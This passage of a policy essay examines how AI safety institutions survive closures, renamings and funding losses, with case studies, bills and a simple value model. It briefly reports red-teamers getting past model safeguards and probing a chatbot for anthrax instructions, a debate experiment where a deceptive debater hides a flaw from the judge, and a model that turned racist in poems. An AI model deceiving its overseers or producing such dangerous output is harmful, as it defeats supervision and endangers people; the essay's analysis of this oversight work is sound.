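| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Network member; helped to launch the Alignment Project in 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Network member; closer partnership with Britain since May 2026 |
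| France | INESIA (its name when founded in 2025) | Network member |
| Kenya | Unclear | Network member |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Network member; also helps to enforce EU law on AI |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (its name when announced in 2025) | Outside the network; present activity unclear |

None of the ten members is much more than three years old, so their ages add up to about 30 years at most. At Lewis's average rate, roughly one of them would be expected to have ended by now, but none has. The numbers are too small to show that the members are less fragile than other government bodies, but there is no sign here that they are more fragile.

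Membership of a network is weak evidence that an institute is healthy, because an office with two staff could send somebody to the meetings. Japan's institute has better evidence in its funding and staffing plans. The government put 8.8 billion yen into strengthening it in a supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 380 million yen the year before. The plan is to increase its staff from about 30 to 60, and then to 100 by the 2028 fiscal year. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for about 200, to match Britain.

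The Japanese institute has kept its name and its work on bias, which is one of eight subjects in its new project to build tests for AI in Japanese. It can now run at least some tests of its own. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) mentions one in which the institute scored how well models could write attack code. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute's first workshop with its South Korean counterpart brought together 30 researchers and engineers but ended without a signed agreement or a plan for joint work.

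Changes of name and mandate are harder to judge than closures. Britain and the United States both changed the names and mandates of their institutes within two years, which seems like a lot for a group of ten. But Lewis excluded simple renamings from his data, so his study can't show how often ordinary agencies are renamed. The two institutes are also the oldest and best known in the group, and ministers have had less time to change the others.

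Nobody seems to have counted how many university centers and company teams have survived. Known cases could also understate how often they close, since a two-person safety group that ran out of money in 2023 would be easy to overlook. A fair count would start with every AI safety organization that existed on a past date, such as January 2022, and find out what each is doing now.

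## Designing safety organizations to last

An AI safety institution can lose its host, its funder or its political patron, and no single measure protects it against all three. Each measure also requires giving something up, usually money, flexibility or access to AI models.

| Measure | Main loss it guards against | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Patron | Statistics on American agencies |
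| Separate legal form | Host | Two successful spin-outs |
| Written exit terms | Host | None; plausible |
| Reserves | Funder | Arithmetic, and one grantee of the FTX Future Fund |
| Several funders | Funder | Some FTX grantees |
| Support from more than one party | Patron | Mixed |
| Open-source tools and published methods | All three, but they save only the work | Several clear cases |
| Successor clauses | Host and patron | Thin |
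| A clearinghouse for outside auditors | Host | None; a proposal |

### Writing the American center into law

Only the legislature can close a body established by statute, and Lewis found that American agencies with this protection ended about half as often as those without it. The law's effect may be smaller than this suggests, because Congress probably writes laws for agencies that already have strong support.

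On 18 June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to write NIST's AI center into law. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. By mid-November it had gone no further, according to AIP's bill tracker entry *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

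H.R. 9363 may have its best chance as an addition to the annual defense bill, which is how Congress passed the AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that, after a contracting failure in 2025, lawmakers planned to use the same route for a program that tracks software vulnerabilities.

The House Science Committee adopted its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) with a few additions. The adopted text would fix some of the center's problems but not others.

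| Problem in 2026 | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Commerce secretary can close the center | NIST must have such a center | The law expires after five years |
| No permanent director | The secretary must appoint one within three months | No fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| A budget of $10 million | Authority for $20 million a year | Congress must still vote the money |
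| A small technical staff | Special pay to attract experts | No more than 15 of them |
| No published tests of American models | The director may publish | Nothing requires publication |
| Companies choose whether to share models | A process for voluntary agreements | Companies can still refuse |

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed raising the amount to $100 million and lifting the limit on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

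If the bill had been law at the start of 2026, events that year might have been much the same. It would have prevented officials from closing the center, but there is no sign that they tried to. They could still have dismissed Collin Burns within days, told the center to stop publishing its assessments and asked its staff to report to the White House.

Other bills would do more. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, lists 17 functions for the center. One is developing ways to detect and label synthetic content, a subject absent from Lutnick's mandate. A statute can therefore protect a line of work as well as an office. But the list also includes choosing high-priority occupations for AI training, and a small center required to do all 17 would have less time for testing.

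Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much longer bill, the Great American AI Act. FedScoop reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. But it would also override many state AI laws, which gives the center's supporters a reason to oppose the bill.

### British answers on statutory powers

Keir Starmer's government at first promised legislation on the most powerful AI systems, which it said in a parliamentary answer would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute". Ministers' later answers were vaguer. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulator for each field. Baroness Lloyd said much the same that October when a peer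 asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute.

The question came up again in the House of Lords in June 2026. One peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister again pointed to the existing regulators. Earlier in the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she had said that the institute had early access because developers respected it.

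Her answers suggest a reasonable argument, which she did not quite make, that companies may show more to a scientific partner than to an office that can block their products. But relying on goodwill failed in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to hold back their models. A British right of access might not have helped either, because an American company would then have faced opposite demands from two governments.

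*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy and treats the power to stop a model as a separate gap. Parliament could also separate these powers, giving the institute a right to examine models and a regulator the power to block them. The testers would then have a secure position without becoming enforcers, although companies would know that a bad test result could reach the regulator.

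### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a legal right to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and request access to their source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does this work through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

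The European AI Office has less legal protection than its powers do. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. Under the Act, the office is a function of the Commission, and every reference to it counts as a reference to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore rename or break up the office, but it would still have to enforce the Act. Only the European Parliament and the member governments together could remove that duty.

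The EU AI Office's basis in law makes it less flexible. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the office has a weaker claim to unreleased models than the British institute, which has had access through goodwill. The office still buys some outside expertise, including from METR. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell whether legal demands produce better information than goodwill.

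### A separate legal form and terms for leaving

GovAI and METR are good evidence for separate legal form, since no host can now freeze their hiring. A group that still needs a host could agree in advance how it would leave. Written exit terms might cover:

- who keeps the name, website and mailing lists;
- whether unspent grants move with the group;
- who may use its data, code and unfinished research;
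- how much notice the host must give before it stops hiring or lets all contracts expire;
- who employs the staff during the move.

FHI, with its frozen website and unspent grant, would have benefited from most of these measures. A year's notice of the hiring freeze would have let its staff plan a move while they still had experienced administrators.

A host has little reason to sign such terms, because they limit its control and may encourage a successful group to leave. The best time to ask is probably when a donor offers a large grant, since the donor can make the terms a condition. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant to FHI in 2018 was such an opportunity. But the donor would have to be willing to withhold the money, and negotiating an exit at the start could strain the group's relationship with the host. No group in the cases here used written terms to leave an unwilling host.

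### Reserves and several funders

Suppose an institute spends £3 million a year and has saved £4.5 million. If all its income stopped, it could run at full size for 18 months, or for 36 months if it halved its size and spending.

However, no institute can halve its costs immediately. If shrinking took six months, the institute would spend £1.5 million in that period. The remaining £3 million would last 24 months at half size, making 30 months in all. Severance pay of £250,000 would shorten that by two months. If the director kept the institute at full size for a year in the hope of new money, only £1.5 million would remain and the total would fall to 24 months, before any severance pay.

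Reserves work even better alongside several funders. If four donors each gave a quarter of the institute's £3 million a year and one withdrew, the institute would be short by £62,500 a month, which its savings could cover for six years. The Alignment Research Center had both reserves and several funders when FTX collapsed, and it came through without much trouble.

Having several donors doesn't protect an institute if their fortunes fall together, as they might if most of the money came from AI shares. More donors also mean more applications, reports and wishes to satisfy. An institute that holds 18 months of savings has put off that much research, and some donors will prefer to help a group that needs the money sooner. An endowment could protect an institute without a time limit, but it costs far more. To draw £3 million a year at 4%, an institute would need £75 million.

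Savings help only if the institute is free to spend them, and a donor may restrict a grant to a single project. Government institutes can rarely build up reserves, because politicians set their budgets.

### Support from more than one party

Support from both parties should protect a government body when power changes hands. MeriTalk reports that Obernolte's bill has five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors and builds on recommendations by a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to give the center enough money and expertise (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

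This support has not yet achieved much. The center's budget is still $10 million, and complaints from both parties have not brought back published tests of American models. Friendly legislators may have discouraged the administration from closing the center, but nobody can show that they did. The British institute has survived under prime ministers from both main parties, though each had a use for it anyway.

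Broad support can also narrow a mandate, because an institution that wants every party's support may have to drop work that one of them dislikes. This happened in Britain without any statute. H.R. 9363 covers cyberattacks, weapons and competition with foreign rivals, but it doesn't mention bias.

### Tools and agreements that somebody else can take over

Open-source tools and published methods let other people continue an institution's work, though they do not keep the institution open. They have better evidence behind them than most other measures, since Inspect and weak-to-strong generalization both have users outside the institutions that produced them.

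Publishing everything would spoil tests like DualChem, whose questions have to stay private. An institute could publish its software and methods but leave a confidential copy of its questions with a trusted partner, who could use them if the institute closed. The partner would need good security, and someone would have to pay to keep the software working.

Agreements with AI companies are harder to pass on. A successor clause names in advance the organization that would take over an agreement if the original party closes or loses its role. It could also settle what happens to confidential data and allow tests under way to continue. The closest example is Scale AI's research contract, which continued through both renamings of the American center. The federal party to such a contract is a laboratory, so the contract probably belonged to NIST, whose name did not change. If so, a new institute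 would be wise to sign agreements in the name of its most stable parent organization, at least while it trusts that parent.

The AI Act's definition of the AI Office works like a successor clause. H.R. 9363 has nothing similar. It requires the Commerce secretary to establish a center but does not mention the existing center's staff, data or testing agreements. The secretary would most likely convert the existing center, and agreements that NIST signed should continue, but one sentence in the bill could remove the doubt.

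Companies may resist successor clauses. A company that trusts a small team of scientists may not want to promise the same access to whichever agency replaces that team, especially an intelligence agency. It might demand the right to cancel if the agreement passed to another agency, and the clause would then protect very little.

### A clearinghouse for outside auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed moving much of the testing to outside auditors. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September, objects that companies now test their own models or choose who tests them. Under its plan:

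1. A federal clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits auditors who meet them.
2. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the system and help new auditors enter the market.
3. When a company needs an audit, the clearinghouse decides which auditor does it.

An auditor would therefore have less reason to please the company to get hired again. If one auditor failed or lost its independence, others could continue. The plan resembles financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the auditors of public companies.

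The Federation doubts that government agencies can do the testing independently. It cites two Supreme Court decisions: *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. If the Federation is right, even a better version of H.R. 9363 could guarantee that the center exists but not that its director can publish unwelcome results.

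The clearinghouse would have the same problem, because it too would be a federal body. A president who could not easily influence twenty auditors might influence the office that accredits and assigns them. The fees are another weakness. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the system could lose much of its income if two of them left. A company with something to hide could also stay out.

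A compulsory system would avoid that last problem. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the American center would certify "independent verification organizations", and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each company would apparently choose its own, which the Federation wants to avoid. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced in July, also requires independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Combining compulsory audits with neutral assignment seems better than either alone, but nobody has tried the combination on AI companies.

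### Protection usually costs access

An organization that depends more on an AI company can usually see more of the company's work. The Superalignment team had access to OpenAI's best models, but it had no protection if OpenAI decided to close it. METR has that protection, but it sees only what companies agree to show it. FHI never had either kind of access.

A statute does not remove this trade-off if sharing remains voluntary. Under H.R. 9363, information that companies give the center would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would probably make companies more open. But if a company told the center about a dangerous flaw, a regulator might have to find independent evidence of it before acting.

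Legal powers can make a safety body less dependent on the consent of those it oversees. The European Commission can examine a model on the market without the company's permission, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without the managers' permission. But both still rely on the company's staff to tell them about problems they haven't thought to look for, and no law can fully guarantee that staff will do so.

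It therefore seems sensible to have both insiders with good access and outsiders whom the company cannot dismiss. Insiders notice more, and outsiders can speak more freely. If a company broke up its safety team, an outside institute that had worked with the team would at least know what work had stopped. This arrangement costs more and duplicates some tests, and it helps only if the insiders are allowed to talk to the outsiders.

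### The case against permanence

Some institutions ought to end. An institute with a guaranteed budget could keep running tests that no longer reveal anything and employing people other groups need. AI changes quickly enough to make this a serious danger. A law written around the British institute's 2023 question sets would have protected tests that are now obsolete. Legislators also cannot foresee every important subject. The House committee had to amend H.R. 9363 to tell the center to study AI systems that do AI research on their own.

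A flexible mandate helps a safety organization last. H.R. 9363, for example, lets officials define which AI systems the center covers and update the definition as the technology changes. But this flexibility also makes the mandate easier to weaken, because officials can drop a subject they find inconvenient.

The bill's five-year limit is another safeguard against an institution that lasts too long. It would force Congress to decide whether the center was still useful. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies are most likely to end at about that age. But the limit could also close a good center if Congress simply failed to agree on renewing it. A safer rule would require an independent review in the fourth year and let the center continue unless Congress voted to close it.

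Writing an institution's name into law may be a mistake. H.R. 9363 would call the American center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name and would undo President Trump's switch to "super intelligence". Accepting a new name was a small concession that let the British and American institutes keep most of their testing. A government that could not rename an institution might cut its budget instead. Legislators who want the work to last would probably do better to protect the staff, the access and the right to publish, and let ministers choose the name.

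## Was building institutions a good bet?

Donors and governments paid for AI safety institutions because they expected researchers to achieve more together than separately. Whether they were right depends on how much of the value lies in people and ideas, which can move elsewhere, and how much lies in the institution itself.

### What an institution might add

One view is that people and ideas are what matter, and institutions are a temporary means of supporting them. The former FHI member whom Sandberg quotes comes close to this, calling the right people and culture the "secret sauce". Sandberg himself describes FHI as a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people to it, and moved on to the next once others had taken it up. If that is an institution's job, closing it does little harm once others are working on its topics.

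Sandberg also gives the best evidence for a rival view, that institutions made these people and ideas possible. Academic funders prefer topics with high prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and FHI's topics had none of these in 2005. Sandberg thinks one of FHI's main roles was to be "a stable organizational home" for them. The same former member says FHI made the subject legitimate and proved that such an organization could exist. The two views are compatible, since a topic may need a home for its first ten years but not afterwards.

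Others stress advantages that exist only inside institutions. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that the British institute was "uniquely able to execute on" some important work. The AI Security Institute advertises early access to unreleased models, priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and "the authority of government". Security clearances are another example, because governments clear people for particular jobs, and access to secrets normally ends with the job.

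Donors can buy some of these goods, such as computing power. Access to unreleased models requires an organization that a company trusts, but it need not be a government. METR, a charity, has staff with desks inside Anthropic. But donors cannot supply clearances or official authority. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four experts at the British institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Few people could safely judge whether its answers would work, although anyone could type the questions.

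### Three careers

Jade Leung, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving have each worked at OpenAI, in a government institute and in at least one other safety organization or team.

| | Before government | In government | Newest posts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | GovAI, OpenAI | British institute; adviser to the prime minister | Vice-chair of the British institute; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
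| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center (ARC) | US institute | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind | British institute | Chief scientist of Resolution |

Leung helped found GovAI at FHI, ran its research and partnerships, and later led governance work at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. At FHI she could work on AI governance when few other places studied it. At OpenAI she presumably learned how a company makes decisions about its models. She also co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, whose subject became the British institute's main work.

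An institution can lose an important person's full-time work without being closed or reorganized. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she was the institute's chief technology officer when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and the technology secretary. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons.

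**Christiano** led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then founded ARC, where METR began. The US government announced his appointment as the American institute's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, the day FHI closed (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He stayed through the change of president and the institute's first renaming, and was a senior technical adviser there in September 2026.

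That month he joined both the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation gives him only a non-voting observer role there.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, but stressed that the number was subjective. He thinks neither OpenAI nor the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable, but that a developer could greatly reduce it without waiting for others. He could have published this opinion from outside OpenAI, but the committee gives him a say in what the company does about the risk.

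Because of his new role, Christiano cannot help the American center with its most important work. He remains an experienced adviser there, but to avoid a conflict of interest he will take no part in any model evaluation or in anything concerning OpenAI.

Irving led OpenAI's Reflection Team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. In an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described an experiment of hers that still shapes his research.

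Barnes was testing whether a debate could help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two people debated a physics problem, one of them defending a false answer, in front of a judge who didn't know the right one. Barnes found ways to stop several tricks that let the liar win, but she couldn't stop the liar from giving a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the liar replied that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Two AI systems might end up in the same position, and Irving says nobody has a good solution.

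He has faced this problem through three changes of employer, which supports the view that ideas move easily between institutions. The experiment used human debaters, so it depended more on OpenAI's willingness to hire Barnes than on its models. A lesson he learned at DeepMind did depend on a model. His team had trained a system called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. After they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write viciously racist poems. He learned from this to distrust the assumption that good behaviour will carry over to new situations.

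TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* reports that after eight years in industry, Irving concluded that companies were "not in a position where" putting safety before economic pressure is "easy to do". He joined the British institute in April 2024. He spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and also joined the British delegation to the Seoul summit. DeepMind could have employed him to write safety cases, but not to represent a government at a summit.

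In 2026 he left to help found Resolution. Resolution lists two members of the British institute's alignment team among its other founders, and more have joined since. So the institute had brought together part of the group that Coefficient Giving later funded with $160 million.

Irving's departure is consistent with what he wrote in 2024 about work only the institute could do, because Resolution does different work. It studies how to align AI far more capable than people, and no company has such a system yet. Irving thinks outsiders can learn about the problem from mathematical models and small experiments. He also expects companies to keep much of their training methods from Resolution, so it will need a company to try out what it discovers.

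After leaving an institution, each of the three joined or founded another, which is hard to explain if institutions add nothing. But none of them depended on a particular institution surviving. Leung could work on governance at GovAI, at OpenAI or in government, as long as at least one of these was hiring.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how much of an institution's value might come after it closes. The numbers are invented.

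1. While it is open, the institution produces 1 unit of useful work a year.
2. Each year it has a chance *h* of ending, so it lasts 1/*h* years on average.
3. Its former staff then produce a share *s* of what the institution used to produce.
4. Each year that work has a chance *d* of stopping, so it lasts 1/*d* years on average.

Expected value = 1/*h* + *s*/*d*

Suppose *h* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1. The institution lasts five years on average and produces 5 units. Its former staff then work for ten years at half the rate and produce another 5. Anyone who judged the institution on the day it closed would count only 5 of the eventual 10 units.

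But the same people would have done something without it. Call their yearly output in that case *b*, and suppose they would have worked for the same 15 years.

Net value = (1 − *b*)/*h* + (*s* − *b*)/*d*

If *b* is 0.3, the net value is 3.5 + 2, or 5.5, and a little over a third of it comes after closure. If *b* is 0.5, the net value is 2.5 + 0, or 2.5. Former staff still produce 5 units after the closure, but they would have produced them anyway. If *b* is above two-thirds, the institution does more harm than good, because its staff would have achieved more elsewhere.

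| Assumption | Total value | Net value if *b* = 0.3 | Net value if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Institution lasts 1 year on average (*h* = 1) | 6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Institution lasts 20 years on average (*h* = 0.05) | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| Former staff achieve little (*s* = 0.2) | 7 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Former staff achieve a lot (*s* = 0.8) | 13 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Former staff's work stops sooner (*d* = 0.25) | 7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

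A donor can use the model to compare preventing closures with helping former staff continue their work. In the starting case with *b* at 0.3, halving the yearly risk of closure adds 3.5 units, and halving the yearly chance that former staff's work stops adds 2. Grants that help people continue after a closure could therefore be worth more than half as much as trying to prevent the closure, and donors can make them without the host's permission.

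The subtraction is too large if the institution keeps people in the field who would otherwise have left. If they would have worked at half a unit a year for only five years without the institution, the subtraction would be 2.5 instead of 7.5, and the net value would be 7.5.

The model also leaves out money. A donor would have to compare the net value with what the same grant could have achieved elsewhere. A government institute with a budget of tens of millions of pounds a year has to achieve far more than a small research group to be as good a bet.

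Finally, the model treats all work as beneficial. Irving was uneasy about safety research at the AI companies because it also speeds up AI progress, though he thinks the benefits are greater in many cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved but also much easier to sell. If such work does more harm than good, an institution that does it is a worse bet the longer it lasts.

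### What the cases reveal about each number

The risk of closure, *h*, is the easiest to estimate, though an estimate based on known cases would be too high because closures attract attention. At the average rate for American government agencies, 3.8% a year, an institution would have an expected life of about 26 years. Nobody has a similar figure for safety institutions. The model also omits repurposing, which can reduce an institution's useful output while it stays open.

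The three careers suggest that *s* is greater than 1 for some people. Leung, for example, probably had more influence as a prime minister's adviser than she had at GovAI. But the average could still be low. If FHI had 40 staff, and nine of them later achieved one and a half times as much as before while the other 31 left the field, the average *s* would be only about 0.34. FHI's former staff almost certainly did better than that, since dozens of others reportedly work in related jobs, but we can't tell how much better from a few successful careers.

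It is too early to estimate *d*. FHI and the Superalignment team both ended in the spring of 2024. If a tenth of the former staff's projects stopped every year, about 76% would still be going now, and if a fifth did, about 56%. We would need a complete list of former staff and their current work to tell these rates apart, and the nine FHI alumni with known later posts are too few.

Nobody has measured *b* either, but it probably varied widely between institutions. In 2005 a researcher who wanted to study human extinction had almost nowhere else to go, so *b* was probably low for FHI's first staff. It was probably much higher for the Superalignment team, since most of Leike's existing alignment team moved into it and would have done similar research at OpenAI anyway. For them, the main benefit of the new team should have been the extra computing power that OpenAI promised, but by most accounts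 little of it arrived.

When Irving moved to the British institute, he expected to have much more impact there than in a company's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed that it was the better choice. They may have been wrong, and Irving was writing to recruit others. But he was comparing the institute with a good job he already knew, which is closer to the right question than whether its staff did well.

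These differences suggest that institutions were a better bet when the field had few jobs. A new research institute today competes for people who could work at METR, GovAI, Resolution or an AI company, so more of its work would have happened without it. This applies less to a government institute, because its staff couldn't use official authority anywhere else.

### Why survival is a poor test

Counting surviving institutions is a misleading way to measure success. FHI closed, but GovAI started there and Leung went on to help build a government institute. The American center still exists, but ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader, and the public can no longer read its assessments of American models.

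The same count would show no change at the British institute in 2026, even though Irving and several colleagues left and Leung gave up her full-time posts. Their departure may have weakened the institute while strengthening the field as a whole, if Resolution uses its money well. Even an institute that keeps its staff can become less suited to its task. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the British institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

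Closing an institution can do harm even when its former staff find good jobs, because it can prevent work they would have done together. A list of their new employers doesn't show this loss.

An institution's survival matters most when what it provides can't be moved elsewhere. If the British government closed its institute, other people could maintain Inspect, and Irving's former colleagues could study debate at Resolution. But the institute's official access to unreleased models would end immediately, and former employees couldn't take it with them.
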